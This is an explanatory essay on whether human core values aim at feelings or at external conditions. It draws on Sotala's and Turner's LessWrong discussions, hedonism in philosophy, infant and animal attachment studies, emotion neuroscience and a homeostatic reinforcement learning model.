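# Do Human Values Aim at Feelings or at the World?

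## The question and the felt-state hypothesis

People want to be safe, to be loved and to be good at what they do. Each of these conditions has a matching feeling, and the two usually occur together. Someone who is loved, for example, usually feels loved. This makes it hard to tell whether a person wants the condition or the feeling. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, mostly in debates over hedonism, a family of theories that give pleasure and pain a special role in what motivates people or in what is good. More recently, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how the brain produces feelings from sights and sounds, and how those feelings lead to choices.

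A person can feel loved without being loved. Suppose Anna has lived with Ben for ten years and feels loved. Ben remembers her birthday, asks about her work and laughs at her jokes. He also despises her, and stays because the arrangement suits him, but he hides this so well that Anna never finds out. If she wants to feel loved, she has had what she wants for all ten years, but if she wants Ben to love her, she has gone without it all that time and does not know.

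A *felt state* is a conscious feeling, such as feeling loved. An *external condition* is a state of affairs that holds or doesn't hold regardless of what the person feels, such as Ben's loving Anna. A *core value* is something a person is motivated to seek for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something they seek as a means, as most people seek money. On the *felt-state view*, core values aim at feelings, and external conditions matter as means to those feelings. On the *world-directed view*, at least some core values aim at external conditions, even if feelings help to produce those values. The world-directed view is the weaker claim, because it allows that people want some things, such as a hot bath, for how they feel.

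### Sotala's guess

One explicit mechanism for the felt-state view comes from a comment on the forum LessWrong. Alex Turner, posting there as TurnTrout (2019), had argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that an event strikes people as a big deal when it changes their ability to get what they want, not when it changes a lot of the physical world. Part of his argument concerned what happens when someone's model of the world breaks down. An *ontology* here is the set of things and properties that exist according to that model. An *ontological crisis* occurs when a goal stated in the old ontology has no clear meaning in the new one. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the human example. Turner's example was a reader of a physics textbook who concludes that love cannot exist because there are only particles.

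Kaj Sotala, who had defined human values in a 2016 paper as concepts formed from situations that once brought reward, replied in the comments. He suggested that people develop ontologies as tools for fulfilling their values, so a person in a crisis can in principle rebuild by working out how to think in the new terms in a way that best serves those values. His example was American property law, which traditionally gave a landowner everything above the land, without limit. After the airplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that in 1946. Sotala guessed the reasoning was that a plane at a sufficient height harms no landowner, and that flying would be hopeless if pilots needed permission from everyone below.

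TurnTrout liked the idea but could not see how the rebuilding works. The person seems to be asking whether a new worldview will fulfill their values when those values seem undefined. The property case does not help much with that, because the judges and legislators knew what they wanted from land and aviation, while the physics reader is no longer sure what she wants.

Sotala answered that the core values were never undefined. Laid out in order, his account runs like this:

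1. An infant starts with simple innate detectors. His example is a drive to make caregivers smile, which needs little more than something that responds to the pattern of a smile.
2. Learning elaborates the detector into a sophisticated model of what "being loved" means. Even the adult version, he suspected, still responds to patterns in sensory data, such as a partner doing something that the person has learned to associate with love.
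3. These patterns cause particular subsystems in the mind to compute feelings: loved or despised, safe or threatened, competent or useless.
4. Other subsystems treat those feelings as the core values and optimize for them.
5. The person develops an ontology because it helps to predict how to get more of the feelings.

The physics textbook changes the ontology at the end of this chain but not the path from a smile to a feeling, so the reader still feels loved when her husband smiles at her, and her core values do not change. Sotala concluded that most ontological crises leave core values untouched, with one exception. Someone who observes their own mind closely enough may come to challenge the assumptions on which the subsystems operate, and that, he wrote, "can get nasty for a while".

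He presented all this as a guess. The comment is full of "I suspect" and "I'm guessing", it cites no experiments, and he said he didn't have a very good model of how the feeling-producing subsystems work. He did argue that their internal models must be fairly well sealed off from the rest of what a person knows, because it would be dangerous to be able to talk yourself into feeling loved while everyone was planning to kill you. The danger in that example is death, an external condition, so the argument explains why evolution would favor feelings that track the facts, but not what a creature with such feelings would go on to want.

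Only the fourth step is contentious. Sotala wrote, "What is optimized for is a feeling, not an external state," and "optimized" has two readings. It could mean that feelings act as a training signal, strengthening some wants and weakening others, whatever those wants are about, or that feelings are the goal. Elsewhere in the thread he plainly means that feelings are the goal. He says that a person unaware of the mental machinery naively thinks they value states of the world, when those states are "just instrumental values". This has the awkward consequence that Anna's own testimony counts for little. If she sincerely says that she wants Ben's love and not the feeling of it, Sotala can answer that it would seem that way to her whether or not it were true.

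Sotala also raised a difficulty for the felt-state view. Things that people first value as means seem to become things they value for their own sake. A child whose parents praise her for sharing toys will eventually share without the praise. If her values have really changed, people can gain new core values, and there is no obvious reason why these couldn't include external conditions. Sotala leaned toward a different picture, which he credited to a writer called Ziz, in which people build changeable strategies and identities on a fixed core of basic desires. An athlete may feel that sport is part of who she is, but she can eventually adjust her identity after a disabling injury. The felt-state view needs something like this picture to be right, at least if the core is to contain only feelings.

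### Four questions about Anna

People easily confuse two questions about Anna's wish for love, and this confusion causes much of the argument over hedonism.

*What caused the wish, and what keeps it going?* The answer is a history that might begin with a smile detector in infancy and include many warm evenings with Ben. Feelings could be almost the entire reason the wish formed and persists.

Suppose she feels a pang of loneliness one evening and rings Ben. The pang may well be what moves her to call, but her aim could still be to talk to him rather than to end the pang.

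A wish is about whatever would have to be true for it to be fulfilled. This is the wish's *object*, and the felt-state and world-directed views disagree only about what that object is.

*What is good for Anna?* She might want something that does her no good, or fail to want something that would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes value hedonism as the theory that all and only pleasure is intrinsically valuable. It makes no claim about what anyone desires. Sumner (1996) points out in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* that the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all thought pleasure was the good, but Sidgwick rejected the hedonism about motivation that Bentham and Mill accepted.

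The best-known precedent for Anna's case belongs under this last question. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) considered a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. Nagel thought this was a misfortune for the man even if he never suffered from it. He argued that, on the natural view, we are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, rather than the reverse.

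That is a claim about misfortune, and a defender of the felt-state view could accept it without changing their view of desire. But it suggests looking at what people grieve over when they learn the truth. Suppose Anna finds Ben's diary. If all she ever wanted was to feel loved, she has lost only the future feeling, because she did feel loved for the past ten years. If she grieves over those ten years as well, she is treating them as years in which she lacked something, and the only thing she lacked was Ben's love.

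### A feeling can cause a desire without being its object

An advertisement can make someone want to visit Lisbon. The wish is about Lisbon, even though it would not exist without the advertisement. Feelings can likewise produce desires that are about something else. Suppose Anna came to want Ben's love because his company felt good, and the wish would fade within a year if his company stopped feeling good. A feeling then created the desire and sustains it. The desire may still be that Ben love her, and if he never has, it has been unsatisfied all along, however pleasant their evenings were.

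Even if feelings produce and maintain Anna's wants, it does not follow that feelings are what she wants. This does not prove that her wish is about Ben.

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, draws the distinction most carefully. An ultimate desire is one that a person does not hold merely because they believe that satisfying it will promote some other desire. Ultimate desires correspond to core values in this report. According to *inferential hedonism*, people have ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain, and want anything else only because they believe it will promote pleasure. According to *reinforcement hedonism*, ultimate desires can be about anything, including another person's welfare, but each one persists only because of its association with pleasure, whether or not the person has any belief about that association.

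The association can be quite loose. Garson's example is a monk with a lifelong, ultimate and never satisfied desire for sex, which persists because he enjoys contemplating sex. A person can even want revenge and enjoy imagining it while knowing that carrying it out would probably bring no pleasure. Garson accepts reinforcement hedonism and rejects inferential hedonism, so he believes in the power of pleasure but still holds a world-directed view. Sotala's position falls between the two kinds of hedonism. He makes feelings the goal, as the inferential hedonist does, but he holds that subsystems pursue them, so Anna does not need to believe anything about where her feelings come from.

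Philosophers usually discuss the inferential kind under the name *motivational hedonism*, the claim that everything people do ultimately aims at their own pleasure or at avoiding their own displeasure. Joseph Butler attacked it in 1729 with a list of passions whose objects are not pleasure, including the one Anna has, the desire "of being beloved". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry, the hedonist can grant that people desire love and esteem, but insist that they do so only because they think these will or might bring pleasure. The dispute is therefore over whether anyone's desire for love is *basic*, meaning that the person has it independently of any thought about what else love might bring about.

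Motivational hedonism and the felt-state view are similar but distinct. Hedonism holds that all ultimate goals concern *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant a mental state is. Sotala lists several feelings, and someone could in principle want to feel competent even when feeling competent is not especially pleasant. If people wanted these feelings only for their valence, his view would be the same as hedonism. The difference does not matter for most of the evidence, since both views hold that what people desire is within their own experience.

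### What each view predicts

Both views predict that getting what you want will usually feel good. Both also allow that a skilled deceiver can satisfy someone who wants the real thing by making her believe she has it. If feelings turn out to shape which desires people form and keep, that would fit either view too. To tell the views apart, we need cases where the feeling and the fact don't match and the person has some chance to respond to the difference.

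| Situation | If the feeling is the object | If the external condition is the object |
|---|---|---|
| Anna must choose in advance between the feeling and the fact | She takes the feeling | She gives up some of the feeling for the fact |
| Something else, such as a drug, supplies the feeling | She stops working for the condition | She goes on working for it |
| A piece of information could spoil the feeling and would help with nothing | She avoids it | She may want it anyway |
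| The outcome will arrive only after her death | She spends on it for the pleasure of thinking about it now | She also spends on it for the outcome |
| Her new ontology has no place for what she valued, but the familiar cues continue | The value survives, and any other source of the same feeling will do | The cues are not enough, and she must find something in the new picture that counts as what she valued |

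A defender of the felt-state view has a reply to nearly every row. If Anna turns down the feeling in favor of the fact, perhaps she couldn't bear the thought of living in a deception when she chose. That may be true, and it would explain what moved her. But if her aim was to have the best feelings she could, she chose badly, because she refused the option with better feelings. To keep the felt-state view, its defender has to say that she misjudged how she would feel later, or that the feeling at the moment of choice outweighed all the later ones. Experimenters can test both claims, at least roughly.

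Without that kind of discipline, the view can't be tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a hedonist can reinterpret any apparent counterexample, for instance by saying that a soldier who accepts a painful death to save her comrades really did it for a half-second's pleasure in her own heroism. Telling such a story gives no reason to think it true. Even designing a study that separates basic from non-basic motives would be a serious challenge, according to the same entry. A single clear case of a basic desire for an external condition would refute the claim that all core values are feelings, but such a case is hard to find, and a defender who meets one can weaken the claim from "all" to "most".

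## From sensory cues to feelings of safety and love

Sotala's chain starts with an infant who responds to smiles and ends with an adult who wants to feel loved. Nobody has traced the whole chain. Psychologists have studied its beginning in newborns and infant monkeys, and neuroscientists have studied the step from cue to feeling, mostly for fear.

### How a crude detector can train a better one

Babies follow faces within minutes of birth. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved patterns in front of forty newborns with a median age of nine minutes, none of whom had yet seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a drawing of a face than to follow two scrambled versions of it or a blank. Most psychologists ignored the result. One-month-old babies, tested by other methods, showed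 no preference for faces, and it was hard to see why an ability would be present at birth, disappear by one month and return at two.

Morton and Johnson (1991) offered an explanation in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, after first describing a replication with 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old. An experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped board to one side in front of each baby, without seeing whether it showed a face, the same features scrambled, or nothing. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. The team then timed how long older babies looked at still pictures. At 5 weeks they looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces, and at 10 weeks they looked longest at the face. At 19 weeks, 12 of the 15 babies looked at the face least, so the preference does not simply grow with age.

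The two kinds of test seem to measure different things. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues followed face tracking over the first five months and found that it fades during the second month, at about the age when the preference for still pictures of faces appears. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies have two separate mechanisms. One, CONSPEC, contains a little inborn information about how a face is arranged and steers the newborn's gaze. The other, CONLERN, learns what people look like and doesn't affect looking until about two months.

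Work on chicks suggests how one mechanism could train the other. A newly hatched chick *imprints* on the first conspicuous thing it sees, meaning it becomes attached to it. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, describe how a chick in a laboratory with no hen will imprint on almost any moving object larger than a matchbox, such as a red box. In the wild, chicks reliably imprint on their mother. They are born inclined to turn toward anything with the head and neck of a hen, though the head of another kind of bird attracts them equally well. A different part of the brain learns about whatever the chick is looking at. When researchers damaged that part, chicks that had imprinted on a red box largely lost their preference for it, while chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed hen kept most of theirs.

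The evidence fits a simple explanation. The chick turns toward hen-like things, and because a hen is normally close by, its learning system receives mostly views of the hen. The inborn tendency could instead act as a filter that lets only hen-like images through to the learning system, but that would be a more complicated mechanism. Because the crude detector only selects the training examples, it doesn't have to contain the richer concept or check it for accuracy.

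The human detector may be about as crude. Three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth might be enough to attract a newborn. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns also prefer other top-heavy patterns, but by three months they prefer only faces. Researchers disagree about whether the newborn's bias is specifically for faces. One alternative explanation is that newborns prefer faces because faces happen to suit their poor eyesight. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski reply that the arrangement of the features matters even when the patterns are equally visible. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, adds that chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns too. The first links of Sotala's chain don't depend on who is right, since either kind of bias would draw a baby's attention to its caregivers.

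His chain does depend on the infant having a *drive* to make caregivers smile, which these experiments leave out. A baby could look longer at a face without wanting anything from it, and Morton and Johnson warned that by "preference" they did not mean motivated interest.

### The cloth mother

The psychologist Harry Harlow studied what makes infants want their mothers. In the 1950s, many psychologists believed that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. *The Nature of Love* (1958) describes how Harlow took newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave eight of them two substitutes each. One was a bare wire frame, and the other was a wooden block covered in sponge rubber and soft terry cloth. Four of the infants got milk from a bottle on the cloth mother, and the other four got it from the wire mother.

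Both groups spent most of the day on the cloth mother, some 15 hours or more once they were a few weeks old. The four monkeys fed by the wire mother went to her for little except milk, though they should have grown attached to her if love came from feeding. Harlow also frightened the infants with a mechanical toy bear that marched and beat a drum. Infants from both groups ran to the cloth mother, clung to her, and after a while turned to look at the bear. In an unfamiliar room, they used her as a base from which to explore, and when she was absent, many froze, crouched or screamed.

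One infant monkey was born a month early, before Harlow's team had made a face for its cloth mother, so it spent its first 180 days with a mother whose head was a plain wooden ball. When the researchers later gave it cloth mothers with painted faces, it turned the heads around so that it saw only the blank side, and did so again each time the researchers turned them back. A single animal is weak evidence, but the case fits the pattern in the chicks, where something simple and inborn (here, probably, a liking for soft contact) determines what the animal spends time with, and the animal then learns the details of that thing, however odd.

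Harlow's monkey experiment supports Sotala's claim that a sensory pattern can be enough to produce something like feeling safe, since terry cloth can't protect an infant from predators. The experiment doesn't show whether the infants wanted the comfort or wanted to be near a protector and mistook the cloth for one, a question that also divides theorists of human attachment. The cloth mother comforted the infants but didn't give them much of what a mother provides. Harlow and his colleagues later found that monkeys raised on surrogates grew up unable to mate normally, and many of the females who did have young neglected or attacked them.

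### What genes can point to

Evolution can easily target softness and face-like patterns, because the nerves that carry these signals run from the skin and eyes to predictable places. The concept of being loved is much harder to target. Children build it over years of experience, and different brains may store it differently, so genes can't specify where it is. For genes to make people care about being loved, something has to connect that concept to a circuit that genes can build.

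Turner (2022), in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, started his argument from a problem in artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a system to value trees can't write code in advance that finds the concept of a tree in a network that hasn't learned it yet. Turner thought that genes face the same obstacle. They could wire up a detector for cute faces, because that detector can take its input directly from the eye. But he inferred that they could not build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, their family or cheating on a partner.

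Turner argued that a circuit could not rely on finding the concept of a person in roughly the same place in everyone, even though brains develop in similar ways. His example was people blind from birth, whose brains are organized very differently. A circuit wired to the concept's usual location would miss it in them, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events of this kind at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3.

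One commenter under the post argued that evolution solves the problem by *proxy matching*. A simple inborn circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the target, and during a critical period the learned concept that best matches the circuit's signal replaces it. The commenter's model was imprinting, which fails as this account would predict, since a chick can imprint on a human or a glider. The commenter also tried to extend the account to jealousy, and suggested that attraction first fixes a person's attention on someone, then inborn responses to smiles, laughter and touch help pick out the idea that this someone is attracted to somebody else. Turner replied that the imprinting cases all rely on things the animal can directly see or hear, so they aren't evidence that genetic mechanisms can locate an abstract concept.

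Another reply, which Turner took more seriously, was that evolution didn't need to start from the eyes and ears. Animals had systems for handling hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of the learning in mammals. When the cortex evolved, these older systems could feed into it through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. Just imagining a threatening stranger with a knife sets off an old bodily reaction, and the newer parts of the brain learn to predict that reaction and plan around it. On this account, the body's state is the pointer. The concept of a dangerous man becomes tied to a bodily reaction that genes already control, so genes don't have to find the concept itself.

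Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this and that older circuits probably play some role. But he asked whether anyone knew that these circuits reach abstract concepts, and he did not see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify.

The genome problem concerns what genes can install, and Turner himself thinks that people learn most of their values. So even if evolution can give us feelings but not the concept of being loved, the felt-state view doesn't follow. Anna may have learned to want Ben to love her. The object of her wish would then be Ben's love, and her genes would have contributed only the circuits that helped her learn to want it.

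### How an innate circuit might latch onto a learned concept

Steven Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and begins life with almost no knowledge, and a Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains genetically specified circuits. The Steering Subsystem has crude detectors for things like skittering spiders, faces and human voices. A spider detector, for example, will react to a centipede and miss a funny-looking spider that sits still.

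What Byrnes calls *short-term predictors* connect the two. Each one uses what the person is currently perceiving or thinking to estimate how the Steering Subsystem is about to react. Suppose a spider runs across the floor and the brainstem produces a jolt of alarm. The predictor compares its estimate with the actual reaction and adjusts itself to reduce the error. After some repetitions, it responds to the thought of a spider, the word "spider", or a particular corner of the basement. Its output can then set off the alarm with no spider in view. Genes don't have to specify where in the cortex the concept of a spider will be, because the predictor learns which cortical activity accompanies the jolt.

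This could easily go wrong. Someone might be daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appears, and would then learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider before the predictor learns anything, and that the predictor stops learning while the person is only imagining things. Forcing attention in this way would steer an adult's thoughts, much as an inborn bias steers a newborn's gaze.

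Responding to other people's feelings takes one more step. Suppose Zoe walks in. Her face triggers a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of one's own species. The signal briefly cuts off attention to your own bodily sensations, so any feeling your cortex represents in that moment is one you associate with Zoe. Predictors that learned from your own feelings now respond to your impression of hers. Signs of her pleasure are rewarding if you regard her as a friend, while signs of her displeasure are rewarding if you regard her as an enemy.

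Byrnes derives a "drive to feel liked / admired" from this circuit, without adding any other mechanism. The circuit responds strongly when somebody looks you in the eye, and people who do that are usually thinking about you. The reward therefore tends to come when Zoe seems pleased and is thinking about you, and over time you learn to want her to be pleased with you.

Byrnes acknowledges that some of this is speculation. He considers the detectors and predictors rock-solid, feels "pretty good" about the parts on attention and on reading others' feelings, and calls his account of specific social instincts "oversimplified at best". The detectors and predictors alone would answer much of Turner's challenge, because they show how an inborn reaction could become attached to a concept even though genes don't specify where in the brain that concept is. This process is only as reliable as the person's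 early surroundings allow. There is little direct evidence for the part about being liked.

If the account is right, it supports Sotala's view of how cues lead to the sense of being loved. Ben's practiced smile would trigger Anna's circuit as well as a sincere one. But the account leaves open what she wants, and Byrnes himself moves between three descriptions that all fit the same circuit. The name of the drive suggests that you want a *feeling* of being liked. His definition says that it is motivating to *believe* that the other person thinks highly of you. When he relates the drive to compassion, he describes it as wanting Ahmed, an imaginary acquaintance, to feel pleasure on thinking about you, which is an external condition.

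### Three accounts of what an emotion is

So far "feeling" has meant both a bodily reaction and the conscious experience that may come with it. Scientists disagree sharply about how the two are related. Sotala's third step, in which subsystems compute feelings from sensory patterns, means something different under each main account.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that all mammals inherit a small set of emotional systems in the older regions beneath the cortex. In *The Archaeology of Mind* (2012), he and Lucy Biven list seven, capitalized as technical terms: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF (the distress of separation) and PLAY. Their main evidence is that electrically stimulating these regions produces organized behavior, such as attack or flight, and that animals will work to turn the current on or off. Panksepp took this to mean that the stimulation feels good or bad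 to them. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay build on his list to suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, plus human cognition and several thousand years of culture.

Panksepp's theory suits Sotala's view best. Sights and sounds would trigger feelings that evolution had already built, and learning would only add new triggers. But Panksepp's list of emotional systems does not match Sotala's list of feelings very well. Feeling loved plausibly draws on CARE and on relief from PANIC/GRIEF, and feeling safe plausibly draws on the quieting of FEAR, but no system on Panksepp's list corresponds to feeling competent.

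Joseph LeDoux did much of the research that made the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, famous as the seat of fear. He later decided that the label was a mistake. In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), he argued that the amygdala belongs to a circuit that detects threats and organizes defenses such as freezing and a racing heart. This circuit can operate without conscious fear. For instance, a threatening picture can produce a bodily response even when it flashes by too quickly for the person to notice. On his view, the feeling of fear arises when the cortex represents the situation as one in which *I* am in danger. LeDoux and Daniel Pine (2016) used this distinction to explain why drugs that make rodents less timid often do little for how anxious patients feel.

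This is a problem for Sotala's fourth step, which makes feelings the goal. If LeDoux is right, much of what drives defensive behavior happens before the feeling or without it, so a person may run from a snake because of a circuit whose activity she never feels. One could restate the felt-state view in terms of those unconscious states, but then the goals would no longer be feelings.

In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2017), Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further and proposes that the brain has no dedicated circuit for fear, anger or love. In her account, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and interprets the resulting sensations using learned concepts, many of them from the person's culture. A pounding heart can be felt as fear on a cliff path and as excitement at a concert. Her evidence includes a 2012 review of brain-imaging studies by Barrett and colleagues, which found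 no brain region consistently and specifically active for any single emotion. Critics say brain imaging is too coarse to settle this, because neighboring cells in a region as small as the hypothalamus can do very different jobs.

Barrett's view reverses part of Sotala's order, in which the feelings come first and the ontology later. If Barrett is right, Anna needs some concept of being loved before she can feel loved, rather than just warm and calm. Her picture of the world would then help produce the feeling, and a large enough change in the picture could change the feeling too.

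The views of Panksepp, LeDoux and Barrett were still far apart in 2025, when a study in *Science* by Isaac Kauvar, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues offered some support for each. The researchers directed unpleasant puffs of air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who had electrodes in their brains. In both species, a fast signal spread through the brain, followed by a slower pattern of activity that persisted. The anesthetic ketamine, at a dose that left people awake, shortened the slow phase. The patients still blinked at each puff but found the puffs much less unpleasant, and the mice also showed less of the lasting response. Panksepp would have expected people and mice to share this pattern. The reflex survived when the emotion faded, which fits LeDoux's separation of the two. The activity was so widespread that it does not look like a single fear center or annoyance center, which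 fits Barrett's view. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still starts from genetically specified circuits beneath the cortex, and still describes its account as a sketch.

### A patient without ordinary fear

A woman known as S.M. has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala on both sides. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) tried to frighten her. They took her to an exotic pet shop, where she held a snake for more than three minutes and kept asking to touch larger ones, although the staff told her they were dangerous. In a haunted house, she walked ahead of the group and startled one of the actors. Horror films did not scare her either. She could feel other emotions, and she understood what fear was.

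Two years later Feinstein's team had her take a breath of air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which is harmless at that dose but produces a strong sense of suffocation. She panicked, gasped for air and clutched at the mask. A pair of twins with similar damage also panicked, but only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers did.

Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and sensors inside the body and brain detect the change directly. This suggests that S.M. lost the route by which sights and sounds produce fear but kept another that starts from the body. The cases are few, and her brain may have reorganized because the damage began early in life. Still, the cases suggest that several routes lead to similar feelings, which makes it hard to believe that a single subsystem computes danger from sensory patterns and outputs the feeling of fear.

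All three theories can explain S.M.'s case. LeDoux can say that she has conscious fear without the amygdala, as he would expect. Panksepp's followers can point to older circuits that survived, and Barrett can point to the bodily sensation from which S.M. constructed her panic. Her case also lends some support to the reply to Turner about the body, because an internal chemical signal that animals have monitored for hundreds of millions of years produced intense fear in someone who was only curious about snakes.

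### Can a belief change the feeling?

S.M. knew that the snakes were dangerous but was not afraid. People with phobias have the opposite problem, and someone who fears spiders will often agree that a spider in the bathroom is harmless but still be unable to go in. This fits Sotala's claim that the subsystems that produce feelings are fairly well isolated from the rest of what a person knows.

Kenneth Hugdahl and Arne Öhman (1977) tested something close to this. They showed volunteers pictures paired with electric shocks until the pictures alone made them sweat slightly, a standard sign of arousal. They then told some of the volunteers that there would be no more shocks. Among those volunteers, the response to circles and triangles disappeared, but the response to snakes and spiders continued even though they no longer had a reason to expect a shock.

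The result suggested that information cannot change some old fears, but it has not held up well. Lauren Atlas and Elizabeth Phelps (2018) trained people to expect shocks after one of two pictures, and then told them that the pictures had swapped roles. The sweating response switched to the other picture immediately, for snakes and spiders as well as for neutral pictures. Phelps and colleagues had already shown in 2001 that information alone can create such a response. They told volunteers that a colored square meant a shock might be coming. The volunteers reacted to the square and showed activity in the amygdala, although none of them ever received a shock.

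All these studies measure arousal, which LeDoux would not equate with fear. They also concern fears that people acquired in a laboratory within the hour, and a phobia that has lasted twenty years might be much harder to change. Phobias can be reduced, though usually more through experience than argument. Lars-Göran Öst reported in 1989 that most of 20 patients recovered or improved greatly after gradually approaching the thing they feared in a single session, which took about two hours on average.

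Even a response that does resist belief need not be inborn. The standard example of a perception that persists despite what we know is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines does not remove the illusion. Yet a survey quoted in the discussion under Turner's post reports large differences among 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. The researchers suspected that growing up among square corners produces the effect. A response can therefore depend on years of experience and still be unaffected by what the person has just learned.

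None of this is about love, and feeling loved seems unusually responsive to new information. Suppose Anna reads in Ben's diary one morning that he doesn't love her, and at lunch he gives her the same smile that has warmed her for ten years. She may feel a trace of the old warmth out of habit, but she is more likely to feel sick. The smile looks the same as ever, but she no longer feels loved because she no longer believes that Ben loves her. If a sealed subsystem were computing "loved" from the smile alone, she would still feel loved.

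Sotala could rightly say that the diary is also a sensory pattern that she has learned to associate with being despised. But it affects her only because she can read it, knows whose it is and understands what it implies about the last ten years. A subsystem that takes all this into account has access to most of what she knows. It may still be sealed off from reasoning that would make her feel loved, since people find it much harder to argue themselves into feeling loved than to lose the feeling when they learn something terrible.

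His own argument from danger supports the same conclusion. Someone who could talk herself into feeling safe among people plotting to kill her would be in trouble, and so would someone who still felt safe after a friend warned her about the plot.

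## Reward and how things come to be valued

In the fourth step of Sotala's chain, parts of the mind treat feelings as the goal and optimize for them. Learning theory has an exact account of optimizing, which is based on reward and makes no reference to feelings. A natural defense of the felt-state view relies on two claims that are open to question: that reward in the brain is a feeling, and that people pursue reward.

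### Reward, value and prediction error

A *reward* is a signal that scores how good an outcome was. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the future reward from a situation, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *prediction error* is the gap between what the learner expected and what it got, and the learner improves by adjusting its estimates to shrink that gap.

Suppose a hug from Ben gives Anna 10 units of reward, and each experience moves her estimate halfway toward the reward she received. On her first evening in his flat, the sound of his key in the lock means nothing to her, so its value is 0. When he then hugs her, the error is 10, and the value of the sound rises to 5. The next evening the error is 5 and the value rises to 7.5. Within a couple of weeks the value is almost 10 and the hug produces little error. If Ben then walks past her one evening without a hug, the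 error is almost −10 and the sound loses half its value.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded activity much like this error in the dopamine cells of monkeys. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired in response to the light instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice did not come.

The key in the lock has value for Anna only because a hug usually follows it. The hug supplies the reward, and learning theory does little to explain why a hug should be worth 10 and not 0. In a computer program, a programmer sets that number, but an animal's brain has to produce it, perhaps from a pleasant feeling, a change in the body, or some signal that is neither.

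### Reward as a fall in bodily need

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) complained that theories of learning tend to be circular, because they define reward as whatever animals seek and then use it to explain what animals seek. They proposed defining reward by the body's needs instead.

Their model treats the state of the body at time *t* as a list of measurements, $H_t$, such as water, glucose and temperature. Each measurement $h_{i,t}$ has an ideal level, or *setpoint*, $h_i^*$. The animal's *drive* is a measure of how far its body is from all the setpoints together:

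$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

The numbers *m* and *n* control how steeply drive grows as the body moves away from its setpoints. If an outcome changes the body by an amount $K_t$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of water and has no other unmet needs, and let *n* be 4 and *m* be 2. Its drive is then the square of the shortage, so drive starts at 100. Each drink supplies 4 units.

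| Drink | Water level before | Water level after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 below the setpoint | 6 below | 100 − 36 = 64 |
| Second | 6 below | 2 below | 36 − 4 = 32 |
| Third | 2 below | 2 above | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Fourth | 2 above | 6 above | 4 − 36 = −32 |

The second drink is half as rewarding as the first, and by the fourth, the water is a punishment. Other needs also affect the reward. If the animal is also 10 units short of food, the first drink lowers its drive from about 141 to about 106, so the reward is only 35. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this result because experiments show that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that serve another. Hunger, for instance, inhibits sexual behavior.

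Reward in this model is a drop in drive, so an animal that stays exactly at its setpoints all day gets no reward, though it may feel perfectly comfortable. Reward is therefore different from being in good bodily condition and, if comfort is a feeling, from that feeling too. A defender of the felt-state view could reply that the drop in drive has its own feeling, such as relief. That may be right for thirst, but it doesn't fit Anna well, because she presumably wants to feel loved for years and not just when the feeling begins.

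Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal maximizing its reward will behave exactly like one minimizing its deviations from the setpoints, provided that future reward counts for less than present reward. Suppose two thirsty animals each start with a drive of 100, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. One drinks its fill at once and earns 100. The other waits one step, so its reward is worth only 90. Without the discount, both would earn 100, even though the second was thirsty for longer. In general, total discounted reward equals the starting drive minus a fixed fraction of the discounted sum of all later drives, so increasing the reward means reducing that sum.

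The proof implies that an animal's goal is hard to infer from its behavior, because seeking reward and seeking a stable body lead to the same actions. The same is usually true of wanting to feel loved and wanting to be loved.

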